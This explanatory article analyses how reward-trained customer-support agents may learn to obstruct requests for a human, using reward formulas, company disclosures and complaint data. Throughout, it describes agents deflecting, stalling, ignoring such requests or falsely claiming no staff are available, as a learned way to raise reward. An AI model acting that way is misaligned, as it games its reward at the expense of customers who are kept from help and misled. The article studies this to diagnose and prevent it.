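# When reward-trained support agents learn to obstruct requests for a human

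## How support agents are trained and what their rewards count

Support agents are AI systems that talk with a company's customers by chat, email or phone and try to resolve problems such as refund requests, locked accounts and disputed bills. The newer ones run on large language models, which generate text and can also operate the company's other software, such as the system for looking up orders. When a support agent cannot resolve a problem, it can pass the conversation to a human employee, which the industry calls a handoff, an escalation or a transfer. Employees' time is expensive, so companies closely track how many conversations end without a handoff.

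Some companies now improve their support agents by reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward for the result, and shifts towards whatever scored well. If conversations that end without a human employee earn a higher reward, training may teach the agent to solve more problems, but it may also teach it to keep customers away from the employees they ask for. The outcome depends a good deal on exactly what the reward counts, and companies publish little about that.

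### A conversation as a series of choices

When a customer writes that a shop has charged her card twice, the agent can answer, ask for the order number, offer to hand the conversation to a human, or hand it over immediately. It chooses among these options again after each of her replies, using the longer transcript, until someone ends the conversation. In reinforcement learning terms, the transcript so far is the state, each message or use of a tool is an action, and the policy is the rule the agent learns in training for choosing its next action. A language model's policy gives each possible action a probability based on the transcript, perhaps 60 percent for asking for the order number and 5 percent for handing over.

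Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of the agent's choices. The agent holds many conversations, often with a simulated customer, and the trainers score each one. An algorithm then slightly changes the model's internal numbers so that choices made in high-scoring conversations become more probable and those made in low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the process as changing the model gradually by sampling many answers and favouring the best. One common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same situation and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. An attempt that scores above the average becomes more probable, even if its score is poor in absolute terms. Fin AI Group, the research team behind the support agent of the software company Intercom, lists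 GRPO among its areas of work.

The reward often arrives only at the end of the conversation, and the simplest version of the method applies it to every choice the agent made along the way. If the agent gets the double charge refunded after asking three clarifying questions, all three questions become more likely, including any that were pointless. Only averaging over many conversations separates the useful questions from the rest. The algorithm also receives the score without the reason for it. A conversation scored as resolved because the customer got her money back shifts the probabilities in the same direction as one scored as resolved because she closed the window.

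### Containment and the two kinds of resolution

Containment means that a conversation ended without a handoff to a human, whether or not the problem was solved. A company can measure it from its logs. Resolution is supposed to mean something narrower, that the problem was solved, so someone has to decide what counts as evidence. The best evidence is the customer's confirmation, but many customers who get what they need leave without giving it.

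Intercom publishes its rules for deciding when its support agent, Fin, has resolved a conversation. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for businesses that rent Fin, Sher distinguishes two cases. A confirmed resolution occurs when the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped". An assumed resolution occurs when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for anything more. The second rule counts a silent exit, in which a customer leaves without confirming a solution or reaching a human employee, as a success. Sher states that this includes a frustrated customer who reads the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates first.

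Several provisions narrow the definition of a resolution. A reply to a greeting does not count as an answer. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never responds, the conversation closes as abandoned and does not count as a resolution. Intercom also does not count a resolution if the customer asks a follow-up question or asks to speak with a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for further help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if a new billing period has begun.

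However, the correction covers only customers who return to the same conversation. The rule does not mention customers who open a new conversation, telephone instead, or drop the matter. One of the provisions for conversations that a human employee joins even has the opposite effect. A business can set Fin to collect information before it hands over a conversation. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying after Fin requests the details, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

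Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, compared "hard" resolutions, which the customer confirms, with "soft" ones, which are assumed from the customer's silence. In an episode of the podcast Chain of Thought transcribed in February 2026, he put the rate of hard resolutions at about 30 to 40 percent of the rate of soft ones. On that ratio, most of Fin's resolutions are assumed. Many of those customers presumably did get their answer, since people have little reason to reply once their problem is solved, but the count doesn't distinguish them from customers who gave up.

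### The metric, the price and the reward

A company's model does not necessarily have the incentives implied by the company's price list, because three separate quantities are involved and an incentive in one may be absent from another.

The metric is what a company reports. Intercom's is the resolution rate, the percentage of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement. The price is what the vendor charges, which for Fin is $0.99 per resolution, confirmed or assumed. The reward is the function that scores conversations, or single answers, during training, and only the reward affects the model's probabilities. A vendor that earns $0.99 when a customer leaves quietly has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the training algorithm doesn't use the price, so the vendor could charge per resolution and train on something stricter. A company that charges a flat fee could also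 train on containment, and customers couldn't tell from its price list.

The metric or the price could still influence the policy in two ways. Trainers could copy the metric into the reward, or the company could use it to choose between models. Reid told Chain of Thought that Intercom tests each new model against the old one on live customers before adopting it, and checks that soft resolutions have gone up and hard ones have not gone down. The ratio between them should stay roughly constant. He said the company needs to avoid "building a deflection machine", deflection being the trade's word for turning customers away from human employees. A company that didn't check hard resolutions could end up choosing whichever model produced the most silent exits, even if training had never rewarded them.

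Reid's check treats confirmed resolutions as the ground truth. They are much better evidence than a customer's silence, but they don't purely measure whether problems were solved. Intercom was surprised to find that slower replies almost always lead to more resolutions, including confirmed ones. Reid guessed that a delay makes the customer feel the bot has done more work.

### What companies have disclosed about their rewards

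The fullest account, though now dated, is from Microsoft. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the use of reinforcement learning in the company's virtual agent, the first line of support for many of its products. The agent used a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system makes one choice, receives one reward and does not plan further ahead. The paper lists escalation to a human employee among the negative reward signals, but the team only monitored escalations and did not penalise the bot for them in training. A hard rule also required the bot to respect a request for a human.

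*Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward for a Microsoft bot whose learned component chose which help topics to show in response to a customer's question. After the final answer, the bot asked whether the problem was solved. A "yes" earned +1 and a "no" earned −1. The team left sessions without a reply out of the training data, so silence was neither rewarded nor penalized. Microsoft tracked an equivalent of Intercom's assumed resolution, called "self help success", as a business metric but did not include it in the reward.

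Tracking assumed successes separately from survey answers revealed at least one problem that assumed successes alone would not have shown. A sister system suggested topics before the customer had typed anything. Its first version ranked them by the estimated chance of a click multiplied by the estimated chance of a "yes". This version raised assumed successes and went into full production. A small continuing comparison with the old hand-written list then showed that the share of "yes" among survey answers was slipping, while assumed successes were still ahead. The team decided the gain wasn't worth the loss and changed the ranking formula.

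Microsoft also ran one experiment that comes close to a handoff penalty. Sajeev and colleagues trained a version to reduce escalations as well as to win "yes" answers, but they don't state how much weight an escalation carried. Compared with the existing system, escalations fell by 2.29 percent and the rate of "yes" answers rose by 4.66 percent. Assumed successes fell by 1.72 percent, which they call interesting but don't explain. It is mildly reassuring that penalizing escalations did not increase these silent outcomes here. However, a policy that picks items for a menu has few ways to put off a customer who wants a person, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that conducts the whole conversation.

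Intercom's Fin is such an agent. In March 2026 Intercom announced Fin Apex 1.0, its own model, which replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 for writing Fin's answers. According to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, Apex took over nearly all English-language chat and email conversations, in a service that resolves almost two million customer issues a week by the company's count. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had built reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes", meant to teach the model, among other things, to tell when an issue is truly resolved and when the customer is still frustrated. In benchmarks that Intercom shared, Apex had a resolution rate of 73.1 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for the best general-purpose models tested.

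Neither account specifies the reward. The closest description is Reid's, on Chain of Thought, but he was speaking before the launch about models Intercom already had in production, so applying it to Apex is an inference. Intercom had trained what he called a resolution model, which estimates whether an answer has settled the customer's question and replaces the signal from real customers. Its estimate was one input to the reward. Other inputs covered answer length and the use of bullet points, and further language models acted as judges. Reid said the hard and soft resolutions themselves did not feed directly into training, because training happens offline, away from live customers.

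In that arrangement, a silent exit can still earn reward indirectly. No live customer walks away during offline training, but the resolution model presumably learned from records of customers who did. The reward would favour the kind of answers that people walk away from if those records labelled silent exits as resolved, but not if the labels came only from explicit confirmations. Reid did not say which labels were used, and nothing else that Intercom has published settles it. More recently, Fin has advertised 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions for Apex 2.0 than for its predecessor, Apex 1.0. That points towards the stricter count, but the figure is a metric and does not show what the reward counts.

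PolyAI, which makes voice agents for telephone lines, trains its model, Raven, through complete conversations with a simulated caller who has a goal, an attitude and a manner of speaking. According to Henderson's *Reinforcement fine-tuning for voice agents*, the reward applies to the whole conversation and favours completing the task, calling the correct software functions, getting the caller to the goal efficiently, and avoiding repetition, confusion and frustration. This appears to reward solving the caller's problem. However, Henderson gives no weights and mentions neither handoffs nor callers who hang up. These are large omissions for a voice agent, because rewarding efficiency could favour a quick transfer or a quick goodbye, depending on how each is scored.

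The most detailed recent reward scheme comes from a research prototype. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trained a small banking agent against a second model that played evasive customers. The agent had six tools, one of which transferred the customer to a human. It earned 1.0 for choosing the right tool for the customer's hidden purpose and lost 1.0 for choosing the wrong one, or 1.5 for inventing a tool. It also received points for procedure and a final score from a judge model. A transfer was therefore penalized only when it was the wrong choice, and it was the right choice for 38 of the 78 customer purposes in the scheme. Before training against the evasive customers, the first version transferred too readily, sending customers with disputed charges to a human when it could have filed the dispute. After training, the agent picked the correct tool in all 12 test scenarios,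 up from 75 percent.

Narayanan and colleagues describe the reward's values as tunable for each deployment and name escalation cost as an example, so a bank that adopted the scheme could also penalize transfers themselves. They do not report doing this. They also do not describe simulated customers who give up and leave, so the published reward assigns no particular value to a silent exit. They suggest that in live use, the judge's mark would be replaced by records that companies already keep, such as resolution markers, callback rates and traces of escalations.

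There is little evidence that anyone trains directly on containment. AWS (2026) reports that Adaptive ML, which sells reinforcement learning software, tested an agent for CCS, a supplier of medical products to people with chronic conditions. An unsigned web summary, *RL Unlocks Continuous Improvement from MVP to Production*, gives CCS's containment rate as an example of a business measure from which rewards are derived. The summary seems to condense a talk by an Adaptive ML founder and may misreport it. It also defines containment as "calls resolved end-to-end". Confusing containment with resolution makes such a reward risky, because a call can stay contained without being resolved.

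### The reward in symbols

No company has published a complete reward, so the analysis uses a simplified one with three quantities. The success credit, r, is the reward for a conversation counted as resolved. The handoff penalty, c, is the reward lost when the agent hands a conversation to a human employee. The failure penalty, F, is the reward lost when an unsolved case is recorded as a failure.

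| How the conversation ends | Reward | With r = 1, c = 1, F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved | r | +1 |
| Handed to a human employee | −c | −1 |
| Recorded as a failure | −F | −4 |

Microsoft's main formula fits this scheme with r = 1, F = 1 and c = 0. A reward is containment-weighted if it penalizes handoffs (c > 0) or gives r for any conversation that stays with the agent. The numbers in the last column are illustrative and don't come from any company. They represent an employer who dislikes handoffs and dislikes recorded failures four times as much.

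Suppose an agent trained with GRPO makes four attempts at the double-charge complaint, and two end in a resolution, one in a handoff and one in a recorded failure. The rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −4, with an average of −0.75. The handoff's reward is slightly below the average, so training makes the handoff a little less probable. Now suppose the complaint is harder, and the four attempts yield one resolution, one handoff and two recorded failures. The average drops to −2, so the handoff's −1 is now above average and training makes the same handoff more probable. (GRPO usually also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change whether the difference is positive or negative.) A positive c therefore doesn't by itself teach an agent to avoid handoffs, because the effect also depends on what the other attempts earn.

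The table has no row for the case where the customer with the double charge leaves with her problem unsolved and nothing on record to show it. Microsoft's training rule would drop her session from the data. A reward that copied Intercom's definition of a resolution would give the agent r, provided that its last message to her was an answer.

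## What counts as obstructing a request for a human

The customer with the double charge will probably ask for a person before she gives up and leaves, whether by typing, clicking a button or speaking on the phone. Obstruction is conduct that delays the requested handoff or makes it less likely, and that the agent adopts because handoffs lower its reward. A company can look for the effect on handoffs in its logs, but no transcript shows whether the reward caused the agent's conduct.

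Research on interface design also uses the term "obstruction", but with a different scope. A classification by Gray and colleagues lists it as a type of dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices against their own interests. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), which applies the classification to car touchscreens, summarises obstruction as making it unnecessarily difficult for users to take actions that benefit them, such as opting out of data collection. That summary leaves open why the difficulty exists. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2023) distinguishes dark patterns from anti-patterns, which harm users through oversight or bad design.

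Obstruction learned in training fits neither category well. Nobody has to design it, but it isn't a random defect either, because the reward favours it. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) argue that a chatbot's dark patterns can emerge without any designer intending to deceive, and they count reinforcement learning among the things that shape what a chatbot writes. However, they write about general assistants and companion bots, not support agents.

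### Deflecting, stalling and ignoring

Deflecting means answering a request for a human with something else. For example, a customer writes, "Can I talk to someone about this?" and the agent replies, "Happy to help! Duplicate charges usually drop off within five days," with a link to the billing page. The reply is polite and may be true, but it doesn't address the customer's request to talk to a person.

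Giving a customer a phone number can also be a way to deflect a request for a human. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs that check conversations, includes a strict test of whether a reply connects the customer with a human. A transfer passes, and so does a ticket that a specialist will handle, a statement that an employee will be in touch, or a link to immediate live chat. Apologies, clarifying questions, phone numbers and general support pages fail. Rejecting phone numbers seems about right when the agent could have transferred the customer directly, but too harsh when the phone line is the only route to an employee.

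Stalling means adding steps or waits before the handoff. The agent writes, "Of course, I'll connect you. What's the order number?" Then it asks for the date of the charge, the last four digits of the card, and a description of the problem, although the customer's first message contained all of this. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes a dark pattern called "adding steps", which breaks the user's expectation that a task will take no more steps than the technology requires. By that standard, a question counts as stalling if the agent already has the answer or the employee doesn't need it. Other questions can improve the handoff. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) report that the customers they surveyed prefer a transfer in which the first agent passes on the context, even if they have to wait longer.

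An agent ignores a request for a human when it carries on as if the customer hadn't made one. For example, a customer writes, "I want a person. Both charges are from 3 May," and the agent responds only to her second sentence: "Thank you. Which card did you use on 3 May?"

Any of the three can come with a false statement. If the agent writes, "No one is available until Monday," while a dozen employees are free, she may leave without asking again. The agent could also promise that a colleague will email her tomorrow and never open a ticket. That promise would pass the *SCOPE* test, which checks only the reply. A false statement doesn't prove that the handoff penalty caused it. A language model with no access to the staff rota may write that everyone is busy just because support agents often write that.

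### Conduct that only looks like obstruction

Suppose the agent answers her request with, "I can refund the second charge now if you confirm the amount. Otherwise I'll transfer you." This delays the handoff, but one such attempt is reasonable because the offer is quick, likely to work and easy to decline. A fourth attempt after three failures is much harder to defend, and it may make the eventual handoff less useful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports on a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a case went to an employee because it was beyond the AI's abilities, customer ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in chats that humans handled throughout. When employees stepped in because an algorithm had detected frustration, they were much less effective at restoring the quality of service. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems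 to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

If every employee is busy and the agent truthfully tells the customer that the wait is twenty minutes, the delay in reaching a human comes from the number of staff. The company may have kept that number low deliberately, but the agent didn't learn to cause the delay.

The agent may also fail to recognise the request. "Could somebody look at this?" might be a request for an employee or just for help, and a voice agent can mishear a plain request. Evaluators can check whether the agent also misses vaguely worded requests for things that don't lower its reward, such as a copy of a receipt. If it recognises those and misses only requests for people, poor comprehension is a less convincing explanation.

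The last behavior that resembles learned obstruction comes from a rule the company wrote into the prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each conversation. If the prompt tells the agent to try two solutions before offering a transfer, the agent is following instructions when it does so. The customer is no better off, but the company can fix the problem by editing the prompt.

### A counterfactual test

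To test whether the handoff penalty causes the obstruction, a company could lower the penalty, retrain the agent from the same starting point with the same simulated customers, problems, prompt and staffing, and measure how often and how quickly requested handoffs happen. It should also retrain a few times with the penalty unchanged, because training runs differ by chance. If the obstruction fades only in the runs with the lower penalty, the penalty was causing it.

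The test adapts an idea from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew this, it would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes this kind of adaptation as a test of whether a system is systematically trying to influence an outcome. It also points out that a trained policy is usually frozen, so the training process does the adapting. The company therefore has to retrain the agent, because telling the deployed agent that handoffs are now free would instead test how it responds to instructions.

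The test also doesn't require deciding what the agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of intention that separates desired effects from accidental side effects, but the definition depends on the agent's beliefs, which are hard to establish for a language model. A change in the handoff rate is much easier to measure.

An agent might respond to every request for a person by offering one fix, which works 80 percent of the time, and hand off whenever the fix fails. With r = 1 and c = 1, this earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average, compared with −1 for an immediate handoff. If the company lowers c to 0, the offer earns 0.8 on average and the immediate handoff earns 0. The offer is still better because the agent is rewarded for solving problems, so retraining should leave it in place, and by this test it isn't obstruction.

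If the fix works only 20 percent of the time, offering it still earns more than handing off immediately, at −0.6 against −1 with the penalty and 0.2 against 0 without it. This reward ignores the customer's time, so even a poor attempt is worth making. If the company also deducts 0.3 for the delay, the offer earns −0.9 with c = 1, still slightly better than −1. With c = 0, it earns −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for handing off immediately. Now the poor attempt should disappear when the penalty is removed, while the 80 percent fix remains worthwhile in both versions. The test therefore identifies what the penalty causes under a given reward, but not everything that wastes a customer's time.

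Lowering the penalty may also miss some obstruction. For example, an agent might stall until half the customers leave, then hand off the rest. If the metric counts each silent exit as a success, stalling earns an average reward of 0 with c = 1, compared with −1 for an immediate handoff. With c = 0, stalling earns 0.5 and an immediate handoff earns 0, so the agent still has a reason to stall. A second version of the test should therefore also remove the credit for silent exits after a request. Stalling then earns nothing extra, while the agent with the 80 percent fix keeps its advantage as long as its successes are real.

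The test can also separate mixed causes. If the prompt requires two attempts and the agent makes four, retraining without the penalty might bring it back to two, in which case only the extra attempts were obstruction. An agent that misses requests for a person might also start to catch them when retrained without the penalty. The reward would then be partly responsible for what looked like poor comprehension.

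Outsiders can't run this test because it requires control of the training. Microsoft's experiment with escalations in the reward came fairly close, but it added a penalty instead of removing one, as the test would, and the bot only chose items for a menu.

### Whether a request should bind the agent

The agent with the 80 percent fix passes the test, but it didn't do what the customer asked. Whether that matters depends on whether asking for a person should be enough to get one.

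The case against is that triage saves experts' limited time for difficult problems. An employee who refunds a double charge that the agent could have refunded is unavailable to someone with a harder case. Dada and colleagues model customer service as a system of gatekeepers, in which cheaper workers or chatbots handle simple problems and pass difficult ones to costlier experts. Their numerical examples also suggest that adding a chatbot can improve service quality, partly by changing when human gatekeepers transfer customers. *SCOPE* reflects a similar view, since it separately checks whether a handoff was warranted and counts an unwarranted one as an error.

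Many people also seem to ask for a human before the agent has had much chance to help. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a survey of 1,001 US adults in which more than half said they try to get around chatbots. Of those, about 44 percent yell "human" or "person". Yet 85 percent of all respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells such systems, commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in the 85 percent figure. Still, if some customers ask for a human because they doubt the bot will work, one good attempt could satisfy them.

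On the other side, *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) extends the right to all customers. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, a state law will require businesses to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. The customer may know things the agent doesn't, such as that she has already tried the suggested fix or that her rent is due tonight. She may also simply prefer a person, and on this view she doesn't owe the company a reason. The Alibaba experiment offers some support for taking that preference seriously. Customers gave lower ratings in chats that the AI handled alone, which the study attributes to the AI's communication style, not a failure to solve problems.

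The triage argument also takes the shortage of employees as given, although the company decides how many to hire. In the base model by Dada and colleagues, the firm decides when to transfer a customer, and she can't insist on an expert or leave before someone solves her problem. The model is useful for working out how a firm should allocate its experts' time, but it can't show how much weight a request should get because it doesn't include requests.

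Much of the disagreement is about whether the request is evidence about what the customer needs or a decision. If it is evidence, a very good chance of fixing the problem can outweigh it, but if it is a decision, the agent may only offer a fix, even one that is certain to work. Pang, in *AI customer service chatbots should not block access to human help*, a reader's letter to *The Straits Times*, takes a position in between, arguing that the bot should automatically transfer the customer and the conversation history after a few failed exchanges. The agent could also put the customer in the queue immediately and offer the fix while she waits. That respects her choice and takes an employee's time only if the fix fails or she declines it.

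Some obstruction, as defined here, could be justified. If c accurately reflects the cost of an employee's time, including the longer wait for everyone else, an agent that delays handoffs because of c is doing what a sensible manager would want, and a defender of triage could fairly object to calling that "obstruction". But this justifies only delays that the agent is open about. A triage nurse tells a patient that others must go first, rather than pretending not to hear him or telling him that the doctors have gone home.

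### Complaints about deployed bots

Customers have reported this kind of treatment for years, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected examples in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). One customer with a credit card payment due that day wrote that the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles, so they expected a late fee. Another received a debt collection notice and couldn't get a human on the phone, while the chat kept directing them to log in to an account they didn't have. A third had spent two weeks trying to reach a live representative about a frozen credit report that was holding up a mortgage refinancing. The CFPB calls the repetitive exchanges "doom loops" and says that unreasonable waits can make it even harder to reach a human.

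Press reports from 2026 describe similar frustrations. Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, blames companies that measure success by deflecting customers, which he says traps people in loops. That is close to the hypothesis about rewards, but the article offers no evidence about the bots' training. Asianet Newsable reported that an American Express cardholder alleged a chatbot had called itself David and claimed to be human. The cardholder got what they wanted, so the bot didn't refuse a handoff, but a customer who believes such a claim has no reason to ask for a person.

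The three complaints to the CFPB date from 2020 to 2022 and are especially weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Even when the report came out in 2023, much of the industry used at least simple rule-based chatbots, which follow a decision tree or respond to keywords. These bots have no reward to maximize, but they can still send a customer in circles. The CFPB says the loops often occur when a problem falls outside the bot's limited abilities. It also says that companies may intentionally replace people with technology to raise revenue, and that cost savings could strongly encourage them to do so. A company can act on that incentive with a rule-based bot that was never trained.

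A complaint about a newer agent has the same limitation. Suppose our customer asks for a person and the agent replies, "I can help with that here. What's your order number?" That reply could result from training with a handoff penalty, a prompt that requires two attempts first, or the lack of a tool for transferring conversations. She would see the same words in all three cases. In the CFPB's description of broken bots, "a frustrated customer only sees a non-functional chatbot". To tell the causes apart, an investigator would need the prompt, the list of tools, the staffing records and the reward. Complaints also can't show how common the problem is, because they don't include customers who got through or those who left without complaining.

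Testing models directly would avoid some of these problems, but existing tests weren't built for this purpose. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models for six dark patterns, such as flattering users or favouring the developer's own products, but none concerns a request for a human. It also couldn't systematically test the chatbot products companies deploy, because those run on private prompts.

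### The argument in four premises

Since complaints can't establish the cause, the case that training produces obstruction has to start from the incentives. It needs four premises:

1. A handoff pays less than keeping the customer, before counting recorded failures.
2. Recorded failures do not make up the difference.
3. The agent can affect whether a handoff happens after the customer asks for one.
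4. Training finds the conduct that does so.

In the running example, a handoff earns −1 and a conversation counted as resolved earns +1, so the first premise holds. The second is less certain because a recorded failure carries a penalty of 4, so it depends on how often the agent solves the problem and how often its failures are recorded. If the first two premises hold, the agent earns more on average by keeping the customer than by handing off, so it has an incentive to keep the customer but not necessarily the means.

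The third premise fails if the company's software transfers the customer as soon as she presses a button and the agent can't intervene. It can still hold if the agent decides whether a typed message counts as a request. The fourth fails if, for example, the simulated customers in training never ask for a person, because the agent then gets no practice at obstructing their requests.

If all four premises hold for some kind of request, training should teach the agent to obstruct requests of that kind. The same agent might stall the customer with the double charge but immediately hand a mortgage payment dispute to a human, because it would almost certainly fail to resolve the dispute and the failure would be recorded.

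## When the handoff penalty outweighs the cost of failing

When a company records every failure, it is easiest to work out whether an agent earns more reward by keeping a customer who has asked for a person. Real companies miss many failures and count some of them as successes, but the fully recorded case isolates the effect of the handoff penalty.

### When keeping the customer pays more

Suppose the customer with the double charge has asked for a person, and the agent must either hand her over now or keep the conversation to its end. Handing her over earns −c. If the agent keeps her, it solves the problem with probability p and earns r, or fails with probability 1 − p and loses F. On average, keeping her earns

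pr − (1 − p)F.

The agent does better by keeping her when this is more than −c. Adding F to both sides gives p(r + F) > F − c, so the condition is

p > (F − c)/(F + r).

With r = 1, F = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6. If the agent solves 70 percent of double charges, keeping her earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, which beats −1. If it solves only 10 percent of mortgage disputes, keeping one of those customers earns −3.5, and the handoff is much better. Raising c to 3 lowers the threshold to 0.2, and at c = 4 it reaches zero. From there on, the agent never gains by handing off, even when it is certain to fail. (At exactly 4, a certain failure and a handoff earn the same. Above 4, the failure earns more.)

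The values of r, F and c are the same whether or not the customer has asked for a person, so her request changes the agent's best choice only if it changes p. It might lower p, since someone who wants a person may have less patience for troubleshooting. But if p drops from 0.7 to 0.65, the agent still gets more reward by keeping her, as it did before she asked, and deflecting her request keeps her with the agent.

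As long as c is well below F, the agent keeps only customers it has a fair chance of helping and hands over the hopeless cases. It would keep those too if the company penalised a handoff at least as heavily as a recorded failure. Few companies would choose to do that, but it could happen by accident if the failure penalty is small. In Microsoft's main formula, with r = 1, F = 1 and c = 0, the threshold for keeping a customer is 0.5, and adding an escalation penalty of 1 would lower it to zero. Microsoft did not disclose the weight it used when it experimented with penalising escalations, so this example only illustrates how small a penalty would be enough.

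### What the right decision would be

An agent that keeps a customer at p = 0.7 might be doing the right thing if employees are expensive. To check, let k be the cost of an employee's time, v the value of a solution and H the harm of an unsolved case, and assume for now that the employee always solves the problem. A handoff is then worth v − k, and keeping the customer is worth pv − (1 − p)H. The handoff is better when

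k < (1 − p)(v + H).

The employee changes the outcome only when the agent would have failed, which is a share 1 − p of cases. In each of those cases, the company and the customer avoid the harm H and gain the value v.

With k = 1, v = 1 and H = 4, a handoff is the right choice up to p = 0.8. An agent with c = 1 wrongly keeps customers when p is between 0.6 and 0.8. For the double charge at p = 0.7, keeping the customer is worth −0.5, compared with 0 for a handoff.

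| Handoff penalty c | Agent keeps customers when p is above | Range of p where this is wrong | Average loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that every value of p is equally common. Tripling the penalty from 1 to 3 makes the loss nine times as large, because the agent keeps more customers and the additional ones are those it is least able to help.

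The penalty of 1 in the second row is exactly what the employee's time costs. A manager who set c by looking up that cost would think it fair, and the agent would still keep too many customers. The reason is that the agent earns r for solving the problem itself and gets no credit when the employee solves it. By handing off, it pays c and also gives up the chance of earning r. The agent's threshold can be rewritten to show this:

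(F − c)/(F + r) = 1 − (c + r)/(F + r).

The correct threshold is 1 − k/(v + H). If r = v and F = H, as in the example, the agent's rule differs only in having c + r in place of k. Because the agent gets no credit for what the employee solves, every handoff carries a hidden penalty of r, and the agent behaves as though an employee cost 2 instead of 1. To get the decision right without crediting the employee's solutions, the company would have to set c to k − v, which is zero here. If a solution were worth more than the employee's time, a handoff should earn a positive reward. Triage can justify some delay, but a penalty equal to the employee's cost is too large unless the reward also counts what the employee achieves.

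That conclusion depends on how good the employees are. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the corresponding threshold for an AI agent that can pass a task to a stronger but fallible model. In customer support, this means a handoff is right when p is below s − k/(v + H), where s is the share of cases the employee solves. With s = 0.8, the threshold is 0.6, the same as the agent's threshold with c = 1. The range of wrong decisions then disappears, because the hidden penalty happens to offset the employees' failures.

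The employees in the Alibaba experiment preserved service quality in cases beyond the AI's abilities, though this took extra time. They helped much less when customers were already frustrated. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* also reports that employees who stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm flagged a problem, could resolve issues effectively and partly restore the customer's mood. If delay explains part of the difference between early and late interventions, an agent that delays a handoff also reduces how much the employee can later help the customer.

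The cost of an employee's time isn't fixed either, since a handoff during a busy hour makes everyone else wait longer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model can send questions to a queue of human experts, and the optimal threshold depends on the length of the queue. If k is 1 on a quiet morning and 3 on a busy afternoon, the correct thresholds are 0.8 and 0.4, but an agent with c = 1 uses 0.6 all day. Its fixed penalty therefore makes it hand off too few customers in the morning and too many in the afternoon.

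### Earlier versions of the rule

Researchers in pattern recognition worked out a similar rule decades ago. A program that classifies items, such as scanned letters, sometimes does better to decline than to guess. In Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the best rule is to reject an item when the chance of classifying it correctly falls below a threshold, which depends on how heavily errors are penalized relative to rejections. *Learning with Rejection*, a later paper on the same problem, gives the example of a telephone system, where the cost of declining is the cost of routing the call to a customer representative.

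This research normally assumes that a rejection carries a smaller penalty than an error. *Classification with rejection based on cost-sensitive classification* (2021) describes this as part of the standard framework and notes that it leads a classifier to reject rather than make a risky prediction. A handoff penalty of F or more breaks the assumption, so the agent no longer has a reason to hand off, even though it still can.

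In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) assigns a cost to each combination of prediction and truth, and the program should choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Elkan also warns against cost tables that are "economically incoherent". The reward with c = 1 has a similar flaw. If the agent rather than the employee solves the problem, the company saves 1, the cost of the employee's time, but the agent's reward goes up by 2.

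Learning to defer, a newer line of research, gives the rejected case to a human expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, were among the first to train a system to predict and to decide when to defer at the same time. When the system defers, its overall quality depends on the expert's answers too. A reward of −c for every handoff, whatever the employee then achieves, is closer to Chow's version, in which the program sets an item aside and nobody scores what happens next.

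### How pay distorts referrals

Economists have studied the same choice in human gatekeepers, who can either attempt a problem or refer it to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper whose chance of success falls as problems become more complex. The firm can calculate how often it wants the gatekeeper to refer, but only the gatekeeper knows how difficult each case is and how well he could treat it. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result for the firm, which may also have to pay the gatekeeper for the number of customers he serves.

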